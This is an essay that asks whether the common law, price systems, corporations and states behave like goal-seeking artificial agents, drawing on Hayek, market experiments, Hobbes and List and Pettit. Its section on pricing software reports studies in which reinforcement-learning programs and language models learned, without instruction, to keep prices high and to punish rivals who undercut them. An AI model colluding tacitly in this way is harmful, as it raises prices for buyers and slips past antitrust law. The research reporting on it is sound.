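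Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that if judges can distinguish precedents with little effort, doing so improves the law on average, however polarised the judges are. The judges' biases tend to cancel out, while the information added by distinguishing precedents stays in the law. They call this the Cardozo Theorem after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who thought judges' eccentricities balanced one another. Some disagreement even helps, because a judge who is happy with a precedent has less reason to refine it.

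The theorem shows that the law improves, which is a much weaker result than efficiency. The law becomes fully efficient only if all judges are unbiased, changing the law is easy for them, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm. A bad first precedent can do lasting damage. The theorem also depends on judges disliking every mistake at least a little. A judge who wanted only to help owners, and did not care about mistakes, would excuse every owner and get half the cases wrong.

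Overturning precedents does not improve the law in this model, because it replaces one threshold with another and adds no information, whereas in the coin-tossing example all the improvement comes from overturning. The two results are compatible because Gennaioli and Shleifer leave out people's decisions about whether to go to court. Whether overturning improves the law in practice depends on which model's process matters more.

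### A test on 461 decisions

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) later tested the theory in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, which followed the economic loss rule through American state appeal courts from 1970 to 2005. The rule prevents people from suing in tort, the law of wrongs such as negligence, when they have suffered only a financial loss. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in rain, the owner must rely on her contract to recover the cost of refitting them, but she can also sue in tort if the rain ruins her furniture. One argument for the rule is that the parties to a building project can agree on such risks in advance and know their business better than a court does.

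Construction suited the test because it is similar from state to state and its technology changed little over the period, so if one version of the rule was best, it should have been best nearly everywhere and throughout. The researchers read 461 decisions and recorded whether each court applied the rule or made an exception. Most states accept certain exceptions, such as one for fraud. The researchers called other exceptions idiosyncratic because courts elsewhere had rejected them on similar facts. If courts were converging on a strict rule, all exceptions would have become rarer over time, whereas if they were converging on a rule with standard exceptions, the idiosyncratic ones would have become rarer.

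The law did neither. Courts made exceptions in 171 cases, of which 57 were idiosyncratic. Exceptions became less common for about twenty years, then more common from the mid-1990s. The researchers note that if they had done the study ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. Colorado courts held that builders owed homeowners a duty that courts in neighbouring Utah rejected in a similar case, and Florida's highest court recognised a duty that lower courts in the state had denied. New York courts made exceptions in 16 per cent of cases and Californian courts in 53 per cent. Differences in region, economic growth, how judges were chosen and judges' politics did not explain the variation.

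Niblett and colleagues examined several possible causes:

- Plaintiffs changed their arguments. They alleged negligence less often and fraud or misrepresentation more often, and this partly explains why standard exceptions became more common. It does not explain the rise in idiosyncratic ones, since courts were adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and refused.
- Judges made idiosyncratic exceptions in 15 per cent of cases where the parties had no written contract, compared with 9 per cent where they had one.
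- When a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a strong defendant, such as a manufacturer, the figure was 18 per cent. When both sides were strong it was 7 per cent. This looks like sympathy for the weak, but the figure was also 18 per cent when strong plaintiffs sued weak defendants, though there were only 34 such cases.
- The US Supreme Court endorsed the rule in a 1986 shipping case that did not bind state courts. Courts that cited it were more likely to rule against plaintiffs, but exceptions had been falling for a decade already, and some judges may have cited it to support a decision they would have made anyway.
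- Experience seems to have helped. States with more cases used fewer idiosyncratic exceptions, and so did courts that had already decided ten.

The study covers one rule in one industry, in an area where lawyers have long disputed the border between contract and tort. Its search missed many early cases that did not mention the rule by name. Plaintiffs probably won those cases more often, so the early fall in exceptions may have been steeper than it appears. The later rise in idiosyncratic exceptions is based on few cases and just misses the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance. It reaches that level when the count includes cases where a court accepted an idiosyncratic exception but found that it did not apply.

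The researchers also accept that an exception might have been efficient because of facts they could not see. But judges who knew the facts dissented more often when the exception was idiosyncratic. At least one judge dissented in 19 per cent of those cases, compared with 9 per cent of cases with a standard exception.

Thirty-five years may be too short for selection to make the law efficient, but slow selection would not explain why the law reversed direction. The reversal is fairly strong evidence against a general tendency towards efficiency, at least where lawyers disagree about which rule is best.

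This evidence is weaker against Hayek's claim that judges help people's expectations to match. Courts applied the rule with its standard exceptions about 88 per cent of the time, and a builder in a state with settled law could plan around it. To test Hayek's claim, one would have to measure how often people correctly predict what the courts will do, and whether their accuracy recovers after a shock such as the arrival of the motor car.

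### Objections to calling it a ruler

Hayek would have disliked Sosa Valle's description of law. He warns that our vocabulary dates from a time when people thought that any order must be somebody's work, so saying that society "acts" or has a "will" invites false conclusions. He prefers to talk about functions, which something can perform without anyone intending it. Oliva quotes Hayek's remark that "society is not a brain", although Hayek thought the two were organised on similar principles.

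The warning is a good reason not to attribute a will to the common law, but it does not rule out steering, since Hayek himself describes grown orders as maintaining themselves. The warning is about wording, so it cannot settle whether attributing a goal to the common law would help predict what courts do. The evidence on construction cases is more useful for that question, and it showed that efficiency predicted those cases poorly.

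Hayek also accepts that rules leave much to the judgment of the people who apply them. He says the picture of a judge deducing decisions from explicit premises "always has been and must be a fiction". Judges rely on trained intuition and a shared sense of what is just, so the judges, rather than the law, appear to rule.

Zywicki and Sanders argue in *Posner, Hayek & the Economic Analysis of Law* that judges rule when they deliberately make law, but that "it is the law that rules" when the law has grown up by itself and judges only put it into words. This argument holds only if there is usually an existing rule for judges to find. Hayek thought that most cases had only one right solution, though he allowed that some might have more. The disagreement between Colorado and Utah is hard to reconcile with that view, because homeowners' expectations of their builders probably don't change much at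 the state line.

In *Hayek, the Common Law, and Fluid Drive* (2005), the legal philosopher John Hasnas argues that Hayek confused customary law with the modern common law, which is partly deliberate lawmaking by judges. Hayek had already granted that judges deliberately improve particular rules. He claimed that nobody designed the system as a whole, and that custom and deliberate improvement constantly interact. That can be true even if judges make some of the law deliberately.

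Hayek also conceded that legislation is sometimes needed to correct grown law. Courts find it hard to reverse a mistaken decision once people have relied on it, and courts may adapt too slowly when circumstances change. His more troubling reason is that the law on masters and servants, and on landlords and tenants, long favoured masters and landlords, who supplied nearly all the judges. So a self-adjusting system can evidently come to favour the people who run it.

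Sosa Valle can reply that the legislators who correct such laws are part of the order too. In *Some Problems with Spontaneous Order* (2009), the lawyer Timothy Sandefur asks how anyone can then tell good changes from bad ones. If a reformer's plan is as much a part of the order as the custom she wants to abolish, calling the order spontaneous gives no reason to side with either. Hayek's answer is that a judge tests each rule against the others and tries to make the whole more consistent. Consistency is not enough, since a perfectly consistent body of law could protect the expectations of slave owners. The law may still steer society if Sandefur is right, but his objection shows that we need a reason besides spontaneity or consistency to trust the direction.

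### Why one might welcome it

Law that nobody designed can restrain people who want to impose their will. In the early seventeenth century the English judge Edward Coke argued against King James I that the common law bound the king too. Hayek thinks this tradition, more than the separation of powers, gave Britain the freedom that other Europeans admired in the eighteenth century. Judges also have less room to do favours when they must state a rule that will apply to strangers in future cases.

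Zywicki and Sanders add that judges, like legislators, cannot foresee all the effects of a rule. On their reading of Hayek, rules that developed over many disputes contain knowledge that no person or committee could have. A little statistical evidence supports the value of such law. Gennaioli and Shleifer cite a 2004 study by Rafael La Porta and colleagues, who found more economic freedom in countries that recognise court decisions as a source of law. But many of those countries share a British past, which could explain some of the difference.

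A servant whose master was also a judge would have found this account of the common law less comforting. Impersonal rules can favour one group for generations, and people who lose under them may have nobody to blame or vote out. The best argument for being governed by law that develops through court decisions is probably that it prevents some of the worst things rulers do, but this argument holds only while a legislature can still correct that law.

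### A legal system without judges

When human judges are involved, it is hard to say how much of the intelligence belongs to the law. *Artificially Intelligent Law* (2019), a thought experiment by the American legal theorist Lawrence Solum, imagines a legal system without them. The system can create and apply legal norms, and revise them by deep learning, a method by which software learns patterns from large numbers of examples. Solum proposed to evaluate it by comparing what it can do with what human officials can do in the same role, and considered whether it could be just and legitimate.

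If a city let such a system run its parking, the system would set and issue fines, monitor how drivers responded and rewrite the rules. If higher fines started to make congestion worse, perhaps because drivers circled for longer to avoid them, the system might lower the fines without any official telling it to. It would then pass the test for agency that a fixed formula fails. The city would still have chosen what the system was trying to improve, so the goal might be the city's even though the system wrote the rules.

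Hayek thought that judges follow many rules they cannot put into words, and software trained on their decisions might learn some of these. If most of the judges were landlords, it could also learn their bias. Solum's system is a clear-cut case, and AI agents might influence law in more piecemeal ways.

### The five questions

It is still uncertain whether the common law holds anything steady against disturbance. If it does, what it holds steady is more likely to be the match between people's expectations than efficiency. Even if those expectations match well, this might be due more to habit or written contracts than to the courts.

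The rules of the common law do change in light of their results, but judges make the changes, and they learn only from the disputes that reach them.

These theories do not require the system as a whole to have a plan. Individual judges may plan, although Hayek thought they should not decide cases by aiming at particular results. Selection would work even if judges decided cases by tossing coins, and the judges in Gennaioli and Shleifer's model ignore what later judges will do.

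The common law is hard to change from within because courts have to respect precedent, but it doesn't seem to resist change from outside. Florida's legislature, for example, narrowed the economic loss rule by giving property owners new rights to sue builders who break building codes. It did not need the courts' permission, and American courts generally treat statutory duties of this kind as an ordinary exception to the rule.

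People can therefore abolish any particular rule, and legislatures often do. Abolishing the whole system at once would be harder, because the bakers and millers would still need some way to know what to expect the next morning.

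## The price system

Hayek applied negative feedback to markets rather than to the growth of law, so prices should be an easier case than precedents. Researchers can also experiment on markets in ways they could not with a court system. They have built small markets in classrooms, disturbed them, and replaced the traders with computer programs.

### Why people use less tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used tin to explain how a price can direct people who don't know why it changed. If a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the metal becomes scarcer and its price rises. A firm that makes cans then has reason to use less tin or switch to something else. If it switches, demand for the substitute rises, and other users of the substitute have to economise too. Most of these people never learn what made tin scarcer, and the cause makes no difference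 to them.

Hayek compared people guided by prices to engineers who watch the hands of a few dials. He added that they "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do". He meant this as praise for the price system, which he thought people would have hailed as one of the greatest triumphs of the human mind if somebody had designed it.

The ignorance he described is only partial. The can maker knows he is using less tin because it costs more, but he doesn't know why the price rose or that he is helping to spread the adjustment. If someone told him about the mine, he would probably still economise, though he might buy some extra tin first if he expected the shortage to get worse. So by the test that Dubarle's argument suggested, this kind of steering does not depend on people failing to notice it.

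### A rule for the next price

Textbooks describe the adjustment with a simple rule:

next price = current price + k × (demand − supply)

Here k sets how strongly the price reacts to a shortage or a surplus. Suppose that at a price p buyers want 100 − p units, sellers offer p units, and k is 0.25. At a price of 30, buyers want 70 units and sellers offer 30. The shortage of 40 raises the price by 10, to 40. The shortage is now 20, so the next price is 45, and the one after that is 47.5. Each step halves the remaining distance to 50, where demand and supply are equal.

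A stronger reaction is not always better. With k at 0.75, the price overshoots, going from 30 to 60, 45 and 52.5 before it settles. With k at 1, it jumps between 30 and 70 forever, and with k above 1, the swings grow.

Suppose the market has settled at 50 and a mine closes, so sellers offer 20 fewer units at every price. The price rises to 55, then 57.5, and ends at 60. The loop controls the gap between demand and supply, not the price, which moves until the gap returns to zero. This fits Powers's point that a control system holds its input steady and lets its output vary. If a government froze the price at 50, it would switch the loop off and the shortage of 20 units would remain.

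In the nineteenth century, the French economist Léon Walras imagined an official who adds up everyone's demand and supply and announces the next price. Real markets have no such official, and Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, calls the procedure a fiction. Sunder also cites a 1960 proof by Herbert Scarf that the procedure can fail to bring even simple economies into balance. Walras's procedure describes what a market might achieve, but not how buyers and sellers who see only their own part of the market could achieve it.

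The American economist Vernon Smith published some of the first good evidence in 1962. He gave each student a private card showing the most they could pay as a buyer or the least they could accept as a seller, then let them call out offers. Prices usually moved quickly towards the level where supply equalled demand, although none of the students knew that level.

*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes how Smith also disturbed his markets. When new buyers joined halfway through one experiment, the price rose above its old level. When he reduced demand after the fourth trading day of another, the price moved quickly towards the new, lower prediction. But in a market where all the sellers had the same cost, the price stayed above the predicted level, and a cut in demand did not bring it down. These changes are close to the disturbances that Powers's test requires,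 and the markets passed in most cases.

Larger markets can take much longer to settle. Hurricane Katrina closed nine refineries in 2005, reducing American refining capacity by 21 per cent, and petroleum product prices were unstable for months. Gjerstad and Shachat use this case in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* to argue that economists have no theory of how prices settle after such a shock.

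### Traders without a strategy

Smith's students were trying to make money, so their cleverness might explain why his markets worked. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this explanation in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* by studying markets whose traders had no intelligence.

The idea came out of a course on computerised trading that Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. His students wrote programs to trade against one another and wanted him to enter one too. He and Gode wrote a single line of code. For a seller, it picked a random price between her cost and $200, and for a buyer, a random price between zero and what the item was worth to him. The program had no memory and no strategy for getting a good deal. When 12 copies of it traded with one another, prices ended up close to the theoretical prediction.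 Sunder and Gode assumed they had made a mistake and spent months looking for it.

Their market was a continuous double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time. A new bid has to be higher than the current highest bid, and a new asking price has to be lower than the current lowest. If a bid of $90 is standing and a seller then asks for $85, the buyer and seller trade at $90, because the bid came first. Each trade cancels all the other offers, and the bidding starts again.

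Gode and Sunder measured efficiency by dividing the traders' actual total gains by the largest total gains possible. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example. Five buyers value an item at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and five sellers have costs of $9, $7, $5, $3 and $1. The total gain is largest when the three buyers who value the item most buy from the three sellers with the lowest costs. The buyers receive items worth $24 to them, which cost the sellers $9, so the total gain is $15. If instead the $10 buyer trades with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $7 seller, and so on down the list, nobody loses money but the total gain is only $5, so efficiency is 33 per cent. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore not enough to make a market efficient.

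The experiment, described in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012), compared three groups of traders in five markets with different patterns of demand and supply. Each market had 12 traders, who knew only their own values or costs. One group was made up of graduate business students, who had four minutes per session. The other two were made up of programs, which had 30 seconds. One set of programs could pick any price from 1 to 200, even if they would lose money. Gode and Sunder barred the other set from offering to trade at a loss.

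*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* gives the average efficiencies, in per cent:

| Market | Random, losses allowed | Random, no losses | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The random programs that could not trade at a loss did slightly better than the business students in two markets, slightly worse in two others, and clearly better in the fifth. Poor trading can still score highly on this measure, since programs that made trades at a loss reached 90 per cent in two markets (first column of results). The measure also does not show how traders share the gains.

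The auction's rules account for much of its efficiency. A buyer who values the item at $180 will bid $90 on average, and one who values it at $60 will bid $30. The first will usually bid more, and only the highest bid counts, so the buyers who value the item most tend to buy early. Low-cost sellers tend to sell early for the same reason. As these traders leave, the range of possible prices narrows around the point where demand and supply meet. Further rounds of bidding also raise efficiency. In Sunder's simplified model, expected efficiency could fall as low as 50 per cent if everyone had only one chance to bid, but no lower than 81 per cent if the bidding could continue.

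Sunder concludes that the rules of markets have a kind of intelligence. This is close to the views of Richard Danzig and of Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who compare markets to AI. The auction is certainly an abstract machine, because it produces nearly the same allocation whether the traders are students or random-number generators.

### How much the random traders knew

Gjerstad and Shachat dispute both of the original paper's main conclusions, that prices converge and that the auction alone makes the market efficient.

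They ran 150 trading periods with the random programs and found that the standard deviation of prices, a measure of their spread, was typically 8.53. It was 1.70 for human traders with some practice and 1.74 for a program with a simple way of learning from past offers. The random programs' prices did narrow during each period, as the keenest traders left, but they were just as scattered when the next period began. Gjerstad and Shachat imagine a grain exchange where wheat contracts sell for $624, $371 and $736 in one morning and the last buyer of the day pays something close to the predicted price. Nobody would say that this market had found its price, especially if the same thing happened every day.

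Their other objection concerns the ban on losses. Gode and Sunder treated it as a budget limit that the market imposes, but an auctioneer can check only whether a buyer has the money, not what the item is worth to him. To enforce the ban, she would have to find out how much each buyer values the item and confiscate any cash he has above that amount. In real markets, people avoid bad deals because they have enough sense to refuse them. Economists call this individual rationality, and the programs without it did badly in the experiment.

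Tubaro agrees that the traders have "more-than-zero-intelligence", since they gain from every trade, though they never try to maximise the gain. She also points to a less obvious requirement, which an auction doesn't impose. Programs that wanted several units had to buy the most valuable one first, as a person might secure drinking water before water for the garden.

Other researchers have found limits to the result. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued that random traders' average price comes close to the prediction only when demand and supply respond about equally strongly to price. *Time Matters* (2021) says that random bidding falls short of human performance when, for example, the supply curve is flat because every seller faces the same cost. Cliff's improved programs, which adjusted their profit margins after watching other trades, behaved much more like people. *Zero-Intelligence Trading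 without Resampling* removes the rule that everyone starts afresh after each trade. Without that rule, avoiding losses no longer makes the auction efficient, and learning helps a great deal.

Gjerstad and Shachat are right about the ban on loss-making trades, since no auctioneer could enforce it. Sunder replies that avoiding losses is such a weak form of rationality that it is hard to tell apart from the market's own limits on spending. That understates the traders' contribution, because they supply all the information about what is worth having. But a more modest version of his main finding survives. If the auction has suitable rules, people who know what they want and refuse bad deals can reach a nearly efficient result without aiming at it.

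### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers increasingly use software to set their prices to increase profit. Competing programs might learn to keep prices high without any human agreeing to it.

A simple example shows why they might. Suppose two shops sell the same thing. If both charge a high price, each earns $10 a day, and if both charge a low price, each earns $6. A shop that undercuts the other earns $14 that day. If the rival responds with two days of low prices, undercutting brings in 14 + 6 + 6 = $26 over three days, compared with $30 for keeping the price high. A program that has tried both often enough will learn to keep its price high, as long as its rival reacts in this way.

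Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues found this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each choice. Their programs had access to the prices from the previous round. The programs usually charged the price with the highest estimated profit, occasionally tried other prices at random, and updated the estimates after each sale.

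The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate, yet they consistently charged more than competing firms would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old price. This is good evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, rather than failing to learn how to compete. This pattern of price changes is also negative feedback, with the high price as the controlled variable.

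Such programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in an unchanging simulated market. A real firm would give up long before then. Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices for competing firms and found that they quickly reached high prices. Small differences in the wording of the models' instructions affected how high the prices went, so a manager could cause the problem without meaning to.

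American law has trouble with this because a price-fixing case normally requires an agreement between competitors. If each firm buys its own program and the programs settle on high prices by trial and error, there may be no agreement.

### The RealPage cases

The best-known legal dispute over pricing software involved a more familiar kind of coordination. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2022 ProPublica published an investigation in which legal experts said the software could lead to cartel-like behaviour. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 and later added six large landlords to the case. According to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026), RealPage allegedly collected confidential information from landlords and ran it through its software to align their rents.

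The department announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. The company did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. It agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to set rents, and to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned prices among competitors. A court-appointed monitor would check its compliance. RealPage also had to stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). A judge in North Carolina approved the deal in a final judgment, but the state's own case was still active, WSOC-TV reported.

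Landlords settled separately. Fowler (2026), in *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, reported final approval of the federal deal with Greystar in March 2026. In June, nine states filed an agreement with another landlord, LivCor (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2026).

People disagreed about how much had changed. Morris, Manning & Martin's *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), a law firm's note, told landlords they could carry on mostly as usual. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* said the settlement gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy".

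The federal case against RealPage ended in a settlement, so there was no verdict on whether the software had raised rents, or by how much. The feature that limited decreases is the most interesting part for a theory of steering, because software that limits decreases but not increases pushes rents upward even when every landlord just accepts its recommendations. Tenants could see their own rent but not the rule behind it, so this would have been steering that most of the people affected could not recognise.

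The main remedy was to cut off the confidential data. That would not have stopped the programs in the 2020 experiment, which responded only to each other's past prices, information that is public in an ordinary shop.

### Whether the market wants anything

Financial reporters often write that the market wants lower interest rates or dislikes uncertainty, but they usually mean that many traders do. Some critics of capitalism go further and claim that competition has aims of its own and imposes them on everyone.

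The best-known statement of this idea is Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Alexander uses the name for whatever makes people produce results they all hate. In one of his examples, fish farms pollute the lake they share. Suppose each of ten farms, if it has no filter, costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $100 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If nobody installs one, each farm loses $1,000 a month, and if everyone does, each pays only $300. But an owner who installs a filter pays $300 to save herself $100, so nobody does.

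Alexander thinks competition makes things worse because it removes the people who would behave better. A factory owner who pays decent wages has higher costs, loses customers to rivals who pay less, and may go out of business first. Whenever someone can gain an edge by sacrificing something of value, the others must do the same or fail, and then nobody has the edge. This is selection, as with the lenders who demanded collateral, but here the survivors may regret what they had to do.

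The blog Nintil replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, when 95 per cent selfish would be more realistic. In the lake example, an owner who gives her neighbours' losses 5 per cent of the weight of her own would value a filter at $145, still too little to justify installing one. With a hundred farms on the lake, she would value it at $595 and install it. A little kindness can therefore be enough when many people share the benefit, but the kind owner still has higher costs than her rivals, so she also needs customers who care or a rule that binds everyone. Alexander accepts that such things slow the process, and mentions coordination through governments and the need to please customers.

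Hayek's view of markets seems to rule out Moloch, because a system that serves thousands of unrelated purposes can hardly have a purpose of its own. In 1945 he described the economic problem as how members of society can make good use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he contrasted the market order with a firm or a household, which ranks its aims and spends accordingly. A market has no such ranking. One person buys tin for cans and another for organ pipes, and they never have to agree on which matters more.

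The two views are more compatible than they look. Hayek denies that a market ranks people's ends, while Alexander describes a pressure on the means they use, which can exist without any ranking. Alexander doesn't believe in the demon either. He says picturing the system as an agent makes it clearer how far it is from being one. Hayek's account also leaves out that prices give more weight to the ends of people with more money, which creates a ranking that nobody chose but that affects who gets what. In Tubaro's example, the buyer who could pay only $2 goes without, however badly he needs the item.

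The tests for agency support Hayek on the narrower question. In a double auction, the goal "make the total gains as large as possible" predicts fairly well who will trade with whom. The auction's rules and the traders' values predict this too, and they also predict how much prices will vary, which the goal does not. A market also doesn't switch to another method when its usual one stops working. If a city banned all new building, higher rents could no longer bring more homes onto the market. An agent that wanted people housed would try something else, but rents would just stay high. The residents might campaign to lift the ban, but the goal would then be theirs rather than the market's.

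### The five questions

Competitive markets hold the balance between supply and demand steady against disturbance. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence that the common law holds anything steady, because experimenters have disturbed markets themselves. The evidence is strongest for simple goods in small auctions and weaker for whole economies, where recovery can be slow and some prices hardly move.

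Prices can change while the rules of trading stay the same. Exchanges and governments write and revise those rules, so they do the learning, rather than the price system. Pricing software is different, since the programs in the 2020 experiment learned on their own when to punish a rival. Planning also happens inside firms and households, which buy tin today because they expect it to cost more in spring. But the random traders made no plans, so a market can allocate goods well without any planning.

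Markets do resist government interference. If the law caps the price of an item at $50, a buyer who would pay $65 and a seller with a cost of $55 can both gain from an illegal sale at $60. The further the cap is below the price that would balance supply and demand, the more such pairs there will be, and the greater the pressure to evade it. But these people are defending their own bargains, and none of them needs to care about markets in general.

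Governments can stop particular markets and change the rules of others, as the RealPage settlement did for one company's software. Replacing prices altogether is harder. Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody had yet designed an alternative that left people as free to choose their work and use their own knowledge. A government can ration tin, but its officials must then find out for themselves which firms could manage with less.

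## The corporation and the state as artificial agents

Companies and governments seem to have aims of their own, unlike the markets they trade in. Newspapers routinely report that a company wants a rival's customers or that a state fears its neighbour, but it is less clear whose aims these are. Companies and states are just elaborate tools if all these aims belong to directors and ministers, but if some belong to the organisations themselves, people have been living with artificial agents for centuries.

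### Hobbes's artificial man

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing the state to an automaton, a machine that moves itself by springs and wheels, like a watch. He called the state an artificial man, bigger and stronger than the people who build it for their protection. Officials are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and advisers are its memory. Equity and laws are its artificial reason and will, so Hobbes's state has a will, unlike Sosa Valle's automaton.

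In a later chapter, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes (1651) argues that a crowd becomes one person when each member authorises the same representative to act for them. Only the representative is unified, because the crowd still contains as many opinions as before. If the representative is an assembly, the majority speaks for everyone, because some of its votes remain after the rest cancel out the minority's. If every member has a veto, the assembly is often "mute", which Hobbes thought especially dangerous in wartime.

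In *The Handover*, the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman (2023) applies the idea to modern corporations as well as states. He treats thinking and acting as separate abilities. Labourers can combine their strength without any say in the plan, and mathematicians can solve a problem together without doing any physical work. As Runciman reads Hobbes, the state is no cleverer than its members, but it has what he calls superagency, the ability to act on a scale none of them could manage alone.

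George Dyson, the historian who suggested that AI may already control us, thinks Hobbes imagined something closer to a brain spread across many people. Runciman objects that Hobbes considered crowds and parliaments stupider than the people in them. Hobbes preferred a monarchy because even a foolish king would settle who was in charge, and the state had to work no matter who ran it. Runciman is probably right, though the artificial reason in Hobbes's list gives some support to Dyson's reading.

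Runciman argues that the design of states and corporations could spread around the world because it works with different people in different places. Denmark and South Korea are both rich but have little else in common. He credits states and corporations with helping to bring about the economic growth and longer lives of the past two centuries. He calls this change the First Singularity, after the futurists' word for a point at which technology transforms human life. States and corporations probably did help, but science and industry were spreading at the same time, and comparing two rich countries cannot separate the causes.

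### Slow AI

The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) told a hackers' congress that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". He said artificial intelligence had arrived by 1844 at the latest, the year Britain began to let people register a company as a legal person separate from its owners.

Stross's argument about companies follows Bostrom's reasoning about resources. All companies need revenue, whether they sell cars or insurance, because one that fails to bring in money will go bankrupt or be bought by a stronger one. Stross compares them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal.

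Selection could make companies look as if they pursue revenue even if none does, as with the lenders who demanded collateral. To find out whether a company does pursue revenue, one has to watch how it responds to a setback. Suppose an airline loses passengers to a new railway. If it cuts fares, drops its emptiest routes and lobbies for a tax on train tickets, it is behaving as if it had a goal.

Stross pays particular attention to lobbying. He argues that car makers, oil companies and road builders together shaped laws and towns to suit mass motoring, with the result that road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year. One of his examples is Ernest Marples, a British transport minister who made money from shares in a motorway builder while the government was closing railway branch lines. If the shares influenced him, his own greed explains much of the policy, which leaves less for the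 car industry's supposed aims to explain.

### A board that disagrees with its directors

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue more carefully that an organisation can have views of its own. They define an agent as anything that forms a picture of its surroundings, has aims, and acts to bring its surroundings into line with those aims. A group agent is an organisation that does this as a unit, using procedures that combine its members' views. Hobbes's majority rule, however, does not always produce consistent views.

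Suppose three directors of a bakery are considering a second shop. They agree that they should open it if local demand will last and the bank's loan is cheap enough, and not otherwise.

| | Will demand last? | Is the loan cheap enough? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but by majority vote the board accepts both conditions, agrees that they are sufficient, and refuses to open the shop. To become consistent, the bakery has to hold a view that most of its directors do not share. It can open the shop, which two of the three directors think is a mistake, or it can keep refusing and deny a condition that two of the three accept.

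This is not a rare accident. If each director answered each of the first two questions by tossing a coin, there would be 64 equally likely combinations of answers, and 6 of them would produce the contradiction, or about 9 per cent. In very large groups the figure would approach 25 per cent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always avoid the problem if it meets three requirements:

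- it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members;
- it gives all members equal weight;
- it settles every question by the same method, looking only at the votes on that question.

A board that lets Ada decide everything avoids the contradiction, but then the bakery's views are simply hers.

The directors can't escape the problem by voting only on whether to open the shop and taking no official view on demand or the loan, because the bank and the shareholders will ask for reasons. The board will also have trouble explaining a change of mind in June if it told its landlord in January that demand would last and told the bank in March that it could afford the loan. A company that keeps contradicting itself is difficult to lend to or make contracts with, so its directors have reason to notice and repair such conflicts.

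List and Pettit hold that the members' opinions and the voting procedure together determine all of the bakery's views, with no extra mind involved. But the bakery's view on a question can't be inferred from the members' views on that question alone. A company's judgments can therefore differ from those of the people in it. This alone does not show that the company is an agent, because a pocket calculator could apply the same voting procedure.

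### Whether only people act

Individualists hold that only people act. The economist Ludwig von Mises wrote in *Human Action* (1949) that the hangman, not the state, executes a criminal. On this view, when a bakery company closes a shop, the ones who act are the two directors who vote for it, the manager who writes to the staff and the person who locks the door.

Defenders of group agency reply that if this hangman resigns, another will carry out the sentence. Stross compares employees to the cells of a body, which die and are replaced, and adds that even chief executives must leave if they damage the company. He offers no systematic evidence, and some studies count against his view. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed senior managers who moved between large American companies and found that some of their habits, such as how readily they took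 on debt or bought other firms, moved with them.

Replacing people is also an incomplete test, because a parking meter charges the same price whoever empties it, yet has no goals. Better evidence would be that an organisation adapts to new circumstances in the same way under different people. Suppose a chain of cafés promotes sandwiches after a tax on sugary drinks, and five years later, under entirely new managers, promotes salads after a rise in the price of bread. Someone who assumed only that the chain pursued profit could have predicted both changes. The chain would be an agent by the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed.

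An individualist can correctly answer that the managers just wanted their bonuses, but the bonus scheme came with the job, and next year's managers will want theirs too. This explanation is compatible with treating the chain as an agent. We need to look at the managers to find out who chose the salads, but we can probably ignore them when predicting what the chain will do after the next tax.

How much the structure matters varies from case to case. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. A few days later, Runciman told the journalist Lewis that the company's unusual structure was probably the explanation (Lewis and Runciman, 2023, *Lewis-Runciman transcript*). The board had only six members, whose job was not to maximise profit and who needed only a majority to remove him. Runciman said it was a bit like ChatGPT firing Altman.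 But within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him had left, because nearly all the staff had threatened to resign. The employees' loyalty and financial interests helped to reverse a decision that the company's rules had allowed.

### Cleverness and consciousness

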